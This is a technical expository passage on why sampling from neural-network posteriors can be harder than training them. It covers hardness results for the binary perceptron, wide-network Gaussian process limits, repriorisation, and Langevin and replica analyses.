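Talwar's construction in this direction starts from a graph, a set of points with edges joining some of them. Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed tour that visits every point exactly once, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

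One construction replaces each edge of a graph with n points by a chain of t links, then doubles every link. Each tour of the original graph becomes 2^(nt) cycles of nt links, because a cycle can use either copy of each link. The construction also adds a separate ring of nt links, which is easy to find. No cycle in the new graph is longer than this ring, whether or not the original graph had a tour.

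The loss is lower for longer cycles, so the ring is always a minimum. If the original graph has no tour, the ring is the only minimum, and a sampler at low temperature returns it almost every time. If the graph has a tour, at least 2^(nt) other minima (more than 10³⁰ when n = t = 10) share the probability, so the sampler almost never returns the ring. A single sample is therefore enough to decide with near certainty whether the graph has a tour. This problem is NP-hard, so an efficient sampler would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

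The loss so far depends on discrete choices of links. To make it continuous, Talwar represents each choice as a corner of a hypercube and puts a small pit at every corner that corresponds to a full-length cycle. In the strongest version, there is another pit of equal depth at the origin, and the function slopes gently towards the origin everywhere outside the pits, so gradient descent from a random start reaches it with high probability. Every local minimum is also global, which is the property that theorists have tried to prove for networks, but sampling from this landscape is still NP-hard.

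The construction is weak evidence about networks. NP-hardness means that every fast sampler fails on some functions in the family, and these functions encode a puzzle. It does not show that the losses of ordinary networks are among them.

Talwar also shows that the difficulty of sampling can change abruptly with temperature. The example uses independent sets, which are sets of points in a graph with no edge between any two of them. The target distribution gives each set a probability proportional to exp(λ × its size). For suitable graphs whose points all have the same number of neighbours, earlier theorems by Weitz and by Sly and Sun establish a critical value of λ, below which an efficient algorithm samples to any desired accuracy and above which sampling is NP-hard. Talwar extends this to continuous functions with the same hypercube construction. A result about sampling at one temperature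 may therefore fail at a slightly lower one.

### A neuron with weights of +1 or −1

Random problems are a better guide to typical difficulty than puzzles built to be hard. The symmetric binary perceptron, which Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová introduced in 2019, is a random problem for which mathematicians have proved a good deal about both tasks. It consists of a single neuron with n weights, each either +1 or −1. There are m = αn training examples, and each is a list g of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. A weight setting x is a solution if

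|g·x| ≤ κ√n for every example g,

where g·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and κ is a positive number called the margin. The loss is the number of examples that violate this condition, and α is again the constraint density. An older, one-sided version requires g·x ≥ κ√n, which amounts to putting every example in its correct class. The symmetric version is easier to analyse because −x is a solution whenever x is.

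A short calculation gives the interpolation threshold. For any fixed x, g·x/√n is a standard Gaussian variable Z, so x satisfies one example with probability p = P(|Z| ≤ κ). There are 2ⁿ weight settings and m independent examples, which makes the expected number of solutions 2ⁿpᵐ. This grows exponentially with n when α is below

α_SAT(κ) = −log 2 / log P(|Z| ≤ κ)

and shrinks to zero when α is above it. A large expected number does not by itself guarantee solutions, since a few unusual datasets could account for it. Proving that solutions do exist below α_SAT, with probability tending to 1, took considerably more work.

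For κ = 1, p is 0.683 and α_SAT is 0.693/0.382, or about 1.82. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples (α = 0.1), about 10²⁸⁴ of the 10³⁰¹ weight settings are solutions.

### Almost all solutions are isolated

The Hamming distance between two settings is the number of weights on which they differ. Perkins and Xu, and also Abbe, Li and Sly, proved that at every α between zero and α_SAT, all but an exponentially small fraction of solutions are isolated, meaning that the distance to any other solution is at least a fixed fraction of n (recounted in El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024, *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*). In many other random problems, solutions break up into distant groups only above some positive density.

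A rough estimate shows why so many solutions can be so far apart. With κ = 1, a million weights and 100,000 examples, flipping one weight changes each scaled sum g·x/√n by only about 0.002. But in a typical solution, some of the 100,000 sums lie so close to the limits at +1 and −1 that a flip pushes about 57 of them across a limit on average. A given flip therefore leaves the solution intact with a probability of about exp(−57), and the chance that any of the million possible flips leads to another solution is below 10⁻¹⁸.

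Flipping k weights breaks only about √k times as many constraints as flipping one, while the number of ways to choose the k weights grows much faster. Other solutions therefore first appear, in this example, about 24 flips away. A sampler that tried random sets of 24 weights would have about 10¹²⁰ sets to choose from.

The same estimate explains why the gap grows in proportion to n. There are about exp(nδ ln(e/δ)) ways to flip a small fraction δ of the weights, and each gives another solution with probability about exp(−cαn√δ) for some constant c. For small enough δ, cα√δ is larger than δ ln(e/δ), so none of these flips gives another solution. With κ = 1, the nearest other solution differs in about 0.002% of the weights for α = 0.1 and about 1% for α = 1.

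Any two different weight settings, except a pair x and −x, give different outputs on some new inputs, so these solutions are not duplicates like those that arise from reordering hidden units.

### Where algorithms find solutions

Fast algorithms find solutions at low densities even when almost every solution is isolated. For small α, an algorithm by Bansal and Spencer finds solutions of the symmetric problem when κ is at least a constant times √α. The proof covers random-sign data, and researchers expect the same for Gaussian data. For the one-sided problem with κ = 0, solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.833. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, report that an algorithm by Jo and Lee provably finds them up to 0.327.

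The accepted explanation is that an exponentially small fraction of the solutions form well-connected clusters, and that algorithms find these clusters. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that at small α one such cluster has a diameter close to that of the whole weight space. An algorithm that always ends in this cluster solves the training problem but almost never returns a typical solution.

At higher densities, algorithms face a different obstacle, the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, it means that two solutions can be close together or far apart but never at an intermediate distance, even if they solve two slightly different datasets. Stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change little, fail because of this gap. If the data change gradually from one random dataset to an independent one, a stable algorithm's output moves in small steps from its first solution to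 an unrelated one, so at some point it must be at an intermediate distance from the first solution. No solution exists at that distance, so the algorithm must have failed at that point.

Isolation holds at every density but concerns only typical solutions. The overlap gap also covers rare solutions, so it can rule out finding any solution at all. For small α, Gamarnik and colleagues proved that such a gap exists when κ is below a constant times √(α/log(1/α)). An overlap gap does not always imply hardness, because some easy optimisation problems also have one.

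Physicists study the rare regions through the local entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance from a chosen solution, divided by n. Baldassi and colleagues suggested that finding solutions is easy when the local entropy around some rare solutions rises steadily with distance. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, worked this out for small α, starting from solutions that satisfy a stricter margin than κ. They measured κ in units of √(α/log(1/α)):

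| κ in these units | Solutions around the chosen one |
|---|---|
| Above 1.429 | Their number rises steadily with distance |
| Between 1.239 and 1.429 | Their number rises, falls and rises again, which is an entropic barrier |
| Below 1.239 | There are none at some intermediate distances, which is an energy barrier |

At α = 0.01, the two thresholds correspond to κ of roughly 0.067 and 0.058, while solutions exist down to a κ of about 10⁻³⁰. Almost the whole range with solutions therefore lies beyond the point where barriers appear. Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for the local entropy under an assumption about how much it varies between datasets, then found the thresholds numerically. The thresholds depend on α in the same way as the proven overlap gap, which supports Baldassi's suggestion but doesn't prove it.

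Counting the solutions at a given distance does not show whether a path leads to them. Barbier (2024), in *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, therefore studied chains of solutions in which each differs from the last by one flip, and compared the calculations with Monte Carlo runs. In the simplest kind of chain, each solution depends directly only on its neighbours. At α = 0.5, such a chain can become completely uncorrelated with its starting point only if κ exceeds about √(0.91 ln n), which is 2.5 for 1,000 weights. This is a very loose constraint, since a random weight setting already satisfies 99% of the examples at that κ. At smaller κ, runs stayed correlated with the starting point when the number of attempted flips was proportional to n. Longer runs escaped, along chains with a more complicated dependence on their past.

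*When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) considers more general paths and finds that they exist only below a critical density, where local algorithms can reach them. This is a statistical-physics calculation, not a proof. It describes where a neuron is trainable, but a walk along these paths would still miss almost all the solutions.

### Why stable algorithms cannot sample

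A uniform sampler must almost always return an isolated solution. El Alaoui and Gamarnik proved that stable algorithms cannot sample uniformly, even approximately, at any density below α_SAT. Their proof compares the solutions of two nearly identical datasets.

Let G be the original data and replace it with

G_t = tG + √(1 − t²)G′,

where G′ is an independent Gaussian dataset and t is slightly below 1. To measure how far the solutions move, they use the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the uniform distributions over the solutions of G and of G_t are at least √(δn) apart, where δ is a positive constant that depends on α and κ. No two weight settings are more than 2√n apart, so this is a fixed fraction of the greatest possible distance. The name for such sensitivity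 is transport disorder chaos.

The change in the data can be tiny, as long as n√(1 − t) exceeds a constant times log n. With a million weights and a constant of 1, changing each number in the data by about 0.002% of its typical size is enough.

The reason is again that a typical solution has many sums close to their limits. The new data shift all αn sums slightly, and some cross a limit, so the old solution x fails. Any other setting near x is most likely to be a solution when the data have not changed, and even then the expected number of such solutions is vanishingly small. With high probability, almost every solution of G therefore has no solution of G_t within δn flips.

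Calculating directly with a random solution of a random dataset is difficult, so the proof first chooses x at random and then draws data that x satisfies. This planted model makes datasets with many solutions more likely, but with high probability it changes the probability density of a dataset by at most a polynomial factor in n. Events that are rare enough in the planted model are therefore also rare in the original one.

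Suppose that a stable algorithm samples accurately from the solutions of both G and G_t. Its output distribution moves very little when the data change from G to G_t, so by the triangle inequality the two sets of solutions would have to be close to each other. This contradicts transport disorder chaos, so the algorithm's expected error is at least a constant times √n.

Stable algorithms include iterative methods that apply a fixed number of suitably smooth steps. Samplers that set one weight at a time and diffusion-based samplers are also stable if their internal estimates depend smoothly on the data. El Alaoui and Gamarnik proved the same result for two kinds of Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) when the data are random signs. One kind has polynomially many gates and a depth of at most a small multiple of log n/log log n. The other has constant depth and up to exp(n^β) gates for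 a small β.

El Alaoui and Gamarnik conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample the solutions at any positive density. A proof would separate the complexity class P from #P, the class of problems that count solutions, and nobody is close to doing that. A Markov chain that moves only between nearby solutions fails because it can never leave an isolated one. Simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and cools slowly, can pass through settings that are not solutions. El Alaoui and Gamarnik suspect that it needs exponential time but leave the question open. Their theorem concerns only exact solutions. It does not apply at a positive temperature, where the Gibbs distribution gives some probability to settings that violate a few constraints.

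### Can an algorithm find even one isolated solution?

An algorithm that cannot sample uniformly might still find a few isolated solutions that are easy to reach. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, proved that in the one-sided problem a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If the algorithm almost always finds some solution, the probability that the solution is isolated tends to zero.

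Their argument uses the isolation of solutions, not the overlap gap. Suppose that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability s. If the data change slightly, the output barely moves, so any isolated solution it finds for the new data lies in a small ball around the old output. Isolation means that the ball contains no other solution, so it contains exactly one with probability about s. The ball can be split into two parts, each with a reasonable chance of containing a solution. Nearby weight settings produce similar sums, so a solution in one part makes a solution in the other no less likely. With a suitable split, both parts contain a solution with probability at least 2s²/9. The ball then contains more than one solution, so this probability cannot exceed 1 − s, and s is at most 0.842.

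For the symmetric problem, Gong and colleagues obtained the same bound only for a weaker kind of isolation, in which the empty region around a solution has a radius somewhat smaller than √n.

Li and Schoenbach showed that the probability goes to zero as n grows, for both versions of the problem, but their result covers a different class of algorithms, called online algorithms. An online algorithm receives the inputs for one weight at a time, across all the examples, and must fix that weight's sign before it sees the inputs for the next. It may use unlimited computing time, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the later inputs.

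Near the end of such a run, with only r weights left, at most one choice of the remaining signs can give an isolated solution. The remaining weights' sets of inputs are statistically interchangeable, so for a suitable r a successful algorithm must almost always give each weight the sign it would have given if that weight's inputs had come next. One fixed rule therefore determines all r signs. The resulting sums must satisfy every constraint, yet lie so close to a limit that changing any one sign would violate a constraint. For large r the sums behave like Gaussian variables, and the probability that they fall in such a narrow range tends to zero.

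Jo and Lee's algorithm is online, so the solutions it finds are almost never isolated. It has one of the best proven guarantees for finding solutions, but its output distribution is far from uniform over them.

### Spare weights and continuous weights

Sampling remains hard for stable algorithms in this model even with heavy over-parametrisation. The theorem of El Alaoui and Gamarnik holds at α = 0.001, where there are a thousand weights per example, as well as near α_SAT. Finding a solution becomes easy as α falls, so at small α stable algorithms can find solutions on the same landscape where they provably cannot sample them.

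However, these results describe growing n at a fixed α, and a network of a given size can have enough spare weights that its solutions are not isolated. With κ = 1, a million weights and 1,000 examples, flipping one weight breaks only about 0.57 constraints on average, so more than half of all single flips lead from one solution to another. By the same estimate, a typical solution has at least one such neighbour until the number of examples reaches about 24,000. This threshold grows roughly as √n log n, more slowly than n, so at any fixed α a sufficiently large neuron has isolated solutions.

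The isolation argument does not carry over directly to continuous weights, because it depends on a smallest possible move, a single flip, that shifts every sum by a definite amount. A continuous weight can change by an arbitrarily small amount, so a solution that satisfies every constraint with some margin always has other solutions near it. Gong and colleagues suggest that the counterpart of an isolated solution would be a small cluster of solutions far from all the others. They leave open whether stable algorithms can find such clusters when the weights lie on a sphere.

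For a single neuron, continuous weights can remove the difficulty. In the one-sided problem with κ = 0, if the weights can be any real numbers within a ball, each example confines them to one side of a flat boundary, so the solutions form a convex region. Minimisation over such a region is efficient, and so is uniform sampling, by the equivalence for convex problems. With weights of +1 and −1, the same constraints leave almost every solution isolated. The hardness therefore comes from restricting the weights to two values, not from the constraints alone.

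Continuity alone does not guarantee efficient sampling, since Talwar's hard functions are also continuous. Networks with hidden layers have continuous weights, but their losses are generally not convex, so neither the perceptron theorems nor the convex guarantee applies.

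## Very wide networks, where sampling has guarantees

Networks with very wide hidden layers have sampling guarantees. As the width grows with the training set fixed, the posterior over predictions tends to a Gaussian distribution, which we can sample exactly with a matrix calculation. A change of variables makes the posterior over weights nearly Gaussian as well. This is the strongest theoretical argument against the asymmetry, because great width also makes training easy.

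### The Gaussian process limit

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of M units, its output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by √M, and all its weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian prior. For any input, the output is a scaled sum of M independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it tends to a Gaussian variable as M grows. The outputs on any finite list of inputs also tend to a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. This one has zero mean, so it is completely determined by its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. This kernel is different from the tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, describe how the argument extends to deep networks,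 one layer at a time.

The posterior follows by conditioning the process on the data. Suppose the n targets y contain independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², which corresponds to T = 2σ² when the loss is the sum of squared errors. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k the list of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. The prediction at x then has a Gaussian posterior with

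mean kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance K(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

The calculation does not require a Markov chain. Most of the computation goes into factorising one n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations, or about 10⁹ for 1,000 examples. It does not involve the weights, so barriers and duplicate solutions in weight space do not affect it. However, the calculation is exact only at infinite width, and it gives predictions but not the weights that would produce them.

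### Turning the posterior into the prior

Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, extended the result to weight space through a change of variables that they call repriorisation. It is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is x·θ for a list of weights θ. With a standard Gaussian prior and a matrix X of training inputs, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, with covariance Σ = (I + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ and mean μ = ΣXᵀy/σ². The new variables

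φ = Σ^(−1/2)(θ − μ)

therefore have a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the prior again.

Hron and colleagues plot a case with two weights and one training example, with input (0.9, 0.5), target 2 and σ² = 0.1. The posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.29 in the direction of the input and 1 in the perpendicular direction. Repriorisation stretches the narrow direction by a factor of 3.4, which makes the distribution round. This helps gradient-based samplers, because the narrowest direction limits their step size. For linear models, Hron and colleagues estimate that the largest usable step is proportional to σ/√n in the original variables and does not depend on n or σ in the new ones. With 256 examples and σ = 0.1, the new variables allow steps about 160 times as large.

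A network is linear in its output weights when the hidden weights are fixed, though not in all its weights together. Let Ψ be the matrix of activations in the last hidden layer, with one row per training example, divided by the square root of the width. Repriorisation computes μ and Σ with Ψ in place of X, transforms the output weights as before, and leaves the hidden weights unchanged. The transformed output weights then have an exactly standard Gaussian posterior, at any width and for any values of the hidden weights.

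The posterior of the hidden weights is their prior multiplied by

det(σ²I + ΨΨᵀ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ yᵀ(σ²I + ΨΨᵀ)⁻¹y).

The hidden weights affect this factor only through ΨΨᵀ, whose entries are averages over the units of the last hidden layer. In a wide network, these averages are close to K for almost every random draw of the hidden weights. The factor is then almost constant, so the hidden weights keep nearly their prior distribution.

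Hron and colleagues proved that as all the hidden layers widen, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the standard Gaussian and the transformed posterior tends to zero. This means that the share of probability in any separate islands of the transformed posterior also tends to zero. In the original variables, the divergence tends to a positive number.

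The two-weight network from the first section shows why width is essential. With M hidden units and its output divided by √M, the network computes (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M)x/√M, where a contains the output weights. For the single example with input 1 and target 1, ΨΨᵀ is the number |b|²/M. With M = 1 and T = 0.05, repriorisation simplifies the distribution of a, but b must still pass through zero to reach the other branch, and its posterior density there is nearly 3 × 10⁷ times lower than at b = 1. With M = 1,000, |b|²/M varies around 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.045. A change of that size alters the factor above by at most about 0.1%, so the barrier has disappeared.

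For a very wide network, one can sample approximately from the posterior without a Markov chain, by drawing φ from a standard Gaussian and reversing the change of variables. The error of this approximation goes to zero as the width grows, but the theorem does not give the width a particular network needs. At finite width, a Markov chain in the new variables can still target the correct posterior.

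A gradient-based chain can behave badly even when the distributions are close. Hron and colleagues also proved that the gradient of the log density approaches that of the Gaussian, except in a region whose posterior probability tends to zero. A chain could still get stuck in that region, although they did not see this in their experiments.

### How much faster the chains mixed

Hron and colleagues tested repriorisation with a Langevin sampler that includes momentum. They used images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and treated the class labels as numerical targets with σ = 0.1. They measured speed by the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as accurately as the chain's correlated samples.

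The largest gain came from a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and 256 training images. Its effective sample size per step was up to 50 times as high as in the original variables. Each configuration ran for three million steps, with step sizes tuned separately for the two sets of variables. The new variables gave faster mixing at every width from 32 to 1,024, and the advantage grew with the width. Further runs varied the number of images and the architecture:

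| Network | Training images | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 256 | Up to 50 times |
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 1,024, 10,240 and 40,960 | About 10 times on average |
| Wide ResNet-20, 128 to 512 channels | 1,024 | At least 10 times |
| Wide ResNet-20, 128 to 512 channels | 10,240 | None |

(A ResNet is an image network with shortcuts around its layers, and the number of channels plays the role of width.)

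A single chain's effective sample size cannot reveal regions that the chain never visited. For the fully connected network, Hron and colleagues therefore also compared three independent chains using R̂, a statistic close to 1 when chains agree. R̂² came close to 1 in the new variables while it was still in the hundreds in the original ones. The ResNet result for 10,240 images is harder to interpret, because both kinds of chain may still have been far from equilibrium after three million steps. Some bias may also remain because the sampler omitted the Metropolis accept-or-reject step, although small step sizes kept the average acceptance probability above 98%.

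### Proposals that do not shrink with dimension

Even a standard Gaussian is hard for an ordinary random walk to sample in many dimensions. Adding noise of standard deviation β to each of D weights typically lowers the log density by about β²D/2. For a million weights and β = 0.1, the drop is about 5,000, so the Metropolis rule accepts the move with probability about exp(−5,000). The steps must shrink as the network grows, which slows the chain.

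Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, combined repriorisation with a different proposal, the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson (pCN) method:

φ* = √(1 − β²) φ + βw,

where w is a new standard Gaussian draw. Shrinking φ slightly before adding the noise keeps a standard Gaussian exactly unchanged. If the target were exactly Gaussian, the Metropolis rule would accept every proposal. In the transformed posterior, acceptance depends only on how much the factor involving ΨΨᵀ changes, and that factor becomes constant as the width grows. Pezzetti and colleagues proved that the acceptance probability therefore tends to 1 for any fixed β below 1. They proved the same for a version that uses gradients.

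The chain mixes fast because its acceptance rate stays high while β stays fixed. A high acceptance rate alone would not be enough, since a chain with tiny steps also accepts nearly every move. In the limit, each step multiplies the correlation with the starting point by √(1 − β²). At β = 0.2, this correlation falls by a factor of e in about 49 steps, however many weights there are.

Pezzetti and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images. As width increased, the acceptance rate of pCN rose steadily, and so did its effective sample size per step at β = 0.1 and 0.2, while an ordinary Langevin sampler in the same variables got worse. All samplers used the same step size instead of being tuned separately, which favours methods that tolerate large steps. At smaller widths, the gradient-based version of pCN clearly outperformed plain pCN.

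The theorem bounds the acceptance probability but not the mixing time. An earlier theorem by Hairer, Stuart and Vollmer gives conditions under which pCN mixes at a rate that does not deteriorate with dimension. The main condition is, roughly, a positive lower bound on the acceptance probability. Pezzetti and colleagues expect the earlier theorem to apply to wide networks but left the proof to future work.

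### When training is itself a posterior draw

In a linear model, ordinary training can produce an exact posterior sample. Suppose the model outputs θ₁ + θ₂, the target is 1 and the data has no noise. Gradient flow moves the sum θ₁ + θ₂ to 1 without changing the difference θ₁ − θ₂. If the starting weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian prior, the difference has variance 2 and is independent of the sum. Conditioning on a sum of 1 therefore does not change the distribution of the difference, so the trained weights are an exact draw from the posterior.

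Matthews and colleagues proposed this method, sample-then-optimise, in 2017. It works for any linear model with a standard Gaussian prior, because training changes only the combinations of weights that the data determine. Training from each new random start gives an independent sample, so sampling takes no more computation than repeated training.

If training changes only a wide network's output weights, the hidden layers supply fixed random features. Lee and colleagues show that at infinite width the trained predictions are then draws from the Gaussian process posterior. Repriorisation extends the idea to noisy targets.

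When training changes all the weights, the result is different, even though a very wide network is still almost linear in its weights near the starting point. Let f₀ be the random function that the network computes before training, and X the training inputs. After training, the output at x is

f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where Θ is the tangent kernel. To turn f₀ into a posterior draw, the correction would have to use K in place of Θ, because K is the covariance of f₀. The two kernels generally differ, so Lee and colleagues conclude that full training does not sample the posterior of any probabilistic model. They name one possible exception, networks with no nonlinearity and no bias terms, where the two kernels are proportional.

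Full training and posterior sampling can give substantially different average predictions. Suppose a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, standard Gaussian weights and no biases is trained on a single example. At an input of the same length perpendicular to the training input, the posterior mean is 1/π, or about 0.32, times the target. Full training gives half that on average over random starts, because the first-layer weights contribute nothing to the tangent kernel at perpendicular inputs but double it at the training input. More runs from new random starts would reduce the noise in this average but would not bring it closer to the posterior mean.

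### Fast descent, then slow diffusion

Adding noise to full training can correct this if the training runs long enough. *Connecting NTK and NNGP* (Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2023) analyses Langevin dynamics in infinitely wide networks with a finite training set and a small penalty on large weights. It calculates how the average prediction changes over time and finds two phases at low temperature.

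At first, the loss gradient is much stronger than the noise and the penalty. The network follows the tangent-kernel solution and reaches a loss of order T in a time of order 1, which does not grow as T falls. The gradient is then weak enough that the noise and the penalty also matter, and the weights begin to diffuse among solutions. This second phase has a time scale of s²/T, where s² is the prior variance of the weights, and ends at the Gaussian process posterior. With s = 1 and T = 0.001, diffusion takes on the order of a thousand times as long as the descent.

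The hidden weights drift almost as they would without any data, losing correlation with their starting values at the rate T/s². The remaining loss gradient keeps the output weights aligned with the hidden weights, so the training error stays low. Because the drift meets no energy barrier, the waiting time grows only as 1/T, compared with roughly exp(1/T) in the two-weight network. Sampling a very wide network is slower than training it, but only by a factor proportional to 1/T.

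Stopping after the descent can change the predictions. For a network with a sigmoid-like activation on a task with two CIFAR-10 classes, Avidan and colleagues calculated that accuracy rose by 10% during diffusion when the initial weights were small and the prior was broad. With large initial weights and a narrow prior, accuracy was 12% better at the end of the descent than at equilibrium. The approach to equilibrium was not always steady, so sampling may not have finished even when a prediction stays flat for a while.

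In finite networks, the predictions may equilibrate well before the weights. In *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020) considered full equilibration of the weights unrealistic because the loss is not convex, but thought the average outputs might equilibrate sooner. They cite earlier simulations with fully connected and convolutional networks that support this.

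### Mean-field networks and low temperature

The results so far are for networks that divide the sum over hidden units by √N, where N is the number of hidden units. A mean-field network divides the sum by N instead, so its output is an average over units. Individual units then have to change appreciably to fit the data, and the network can learn features suited to the task.

Under this scaling, a loss that is convex in the network's output is also convex in the distribution of units, even though it is not convex in their weights. Mixing two populations of units half and half averages their outputs, so the loss of the mixture is at most the average of the two original losses. Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds noise and a penalty on large weights, and under suitable conditions the distribution of units then has a unique equilibrium.

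Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024), in *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality...*, proved a lower bound on the dynamics' rate of convergence to equilibrium that does not depend on N. Earlier standard arguments gave bounds that became useless as N grew. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, including some with ReLU units, if the loss is convex, smooth and of bounded slope. The square loss has bounded slope only if it is modified.

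The bound on the equilibration time depends very strongly on temperature. Let τ be the variance of the noise per unit of time and λ the strength of the penalty. With the other constants fixed, the bound contains a term exp(c/(λ³τ²)), where c is a constant. Setting λ and all the constants in the full formula to 1 gives an upper bound of about 400 at τ = 1 and about 10⁹⁶ at τ = 0.1. Actual chains may be much faster. But a close fit to the data generally needs small τ, where the bound is least informative.

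At fixed τ, the equilibrium is a Gibbs distribution with temperature τ/(2N) relative to the penalised loss of the whole network. Widening the network therefore lowers this temperature without worsening the bound, but a small τ is still needed. *Uniform log-Sobolev inequalities for mean field particles with flat-convex energy* (2024) gives a comparable result by a different proof, provided N exceeds a threshold that may itself grow exponentially as τ falls. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) obtains a better rate near equilibrium, typically by a factor proportional to 1/τ. At τ = 0.1 the rate improves roughly tenfold, which is far too little to offset the exponential term.

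A recent training guarantee avoids this dependence on temperature because it does not require equilibration. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) studied Langevin dynamics in deep networks of finite width with the usual scaling in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They showed that when the weights start from the prior, events that are sufficiently rare at the start remain rare throughout training. One such event is a badly conditioned tangent kernel, so the kernel stays well conditioned even if the weights move far from their starting values. The expected loss then falls exponentially towards a positive floor, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature.

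The same noisy process therefore trains at a rate that does not depend on temperature, while the usual bounds on its equilibration time grow exponentially as the temperature falls. This is only weak evidence for the asymmetry, because it compares proven bounds rather than the actual times that training and sampling take. The training guarantee also requires a width that, for one hidden layer, grows as n²/σ², up to logarithmic factors. With 256 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about 6.6 million units, ignoring constants, compared with 1,024 in Hron and colleagues' experiment.

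### Width relative to the amount of data

Whether a network is in the Gaussian process regime depends on its width relative to the number of examples, and having many more weights than examples is not enough. The fully connected network that Hron and colleagues trained on 40,960 images had about 5.3 million weights, or 128 per image, but 40 images for every unit of width. Their theory does not cover this case, although repriorisation still improved mixing about tenfold. The improvement disappeared for the ResNet with 10,240 images, so a low constraint density is not enough to make sampling easy.

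The regime also excludes feature learning, which accounts for much of what makes neural networks useful. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain that in the Gaussian process limit the network's internal representation of the data does not depend on the targets. A network would represent the same photographs in the same way whether it was trained to recognise animals or to estimate brightness. Feature learning appears when the number of examples and the width grow in proportion. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that features also change little in the limit where training follows a fixed tangent kernel. The guarantees for sampling and many of those for training thus rely on the same simplification, that features adapt little or not at all to the task.

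Avidan and Sompolinsky's *Langevin Learning Dynamics in Lazy and Non-Lazy Wide Neural Networks* extends the Langevin analysis to feature learning, but only in linear networks. Mean-field theory allows nonlinear feature learning, but with the exponential dependence on temperature. According to Tsipory and colleagues, mean-field theory also mostly covers networks of two or three layers, and its guarantees at finite width remain limited.

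Wider networks also need more computation per step. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights between two hidden layers and multiplies the computation for the matrix factorisation in repriorisation by eight. In an alternative version, this computation grows as the cube of the number of examples instead. In Hron and colleagues' timings, repriorisation added at most 50% to the time per step, much less than the gain in mixing. But the effective sample size was already close to its maximum at width 1,024 with 256 images, so even wider layers would mainly have added computation. Matching a training set of 50,000 images with a width of 50,000 would require 2.5 billion weights between each pair of hidden layers, and about 10¹⁴ operations for the factorisation at every step.

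## A small solvable network, by calculation and by simulation

The guarantees for very wide networks do not cover networks of ordinary width that must fit many more examples than they have hidden units. For some small networks of this kind, physicists can calculate what a perfect sampler would return without running one, and then compare the result with what real samplers do.

### What a replica calculation computes

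The simplest case is a single neuron whose N continuous weights w lie on the sphere |w|² = N. There are αN examples, each a list ξ of random Gaussian numbers, and w is a solution if w·ξ ≥ κ√N for every example. Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, explains the method that Elizabeth Gardner introduced for this problem in the 1980s. The method's central quantity is Z, the fraction of the sphere that the solutions fill.

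Z depends on the dataset, and its average over datasets can mislead. Suppose that each new example multiplied Z by either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. After 100 examples the average of Z would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But a typical dataset would have about 50 factors of each kind, which gives a Z near 5 × 10⁻⁵³, and a few exceptional datasets would account for the average. The logarithm of Z is a sum of many terms, so its average does describe a typical dataset. Averaging a logarithm directly is difficult, and the replica method gets round this with the identity

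⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over datasets.

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the probability that n weight settings drawn at random from the sphere all solve the same dataset. These n weight settings are called replicas. Averaging Zⁿ over datasets is manageable because the result depends on the replicas only through the overlap of each pair, w_a·w_b/N. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two replicas, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For large N, almost all of the average comes from one pattern of overlaps, which can be found by maximising an explicit function. The next step is to treat n as a continuous number and let it shrink to zero.

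The calculation gives the volume of the solutions and the overlap q between two solutions drawn uniformly at random. With κ = 0 and ten weights per example, q is about 0.06, so two random solutions are nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 weights, the solutions fill about e⁻⁷⁰ of the sphere. As α rises to 2, q rises to 1 and the volume vanishes. Thomas Cover had already proved in 1965, by a different method, that 2 is the exact limit.

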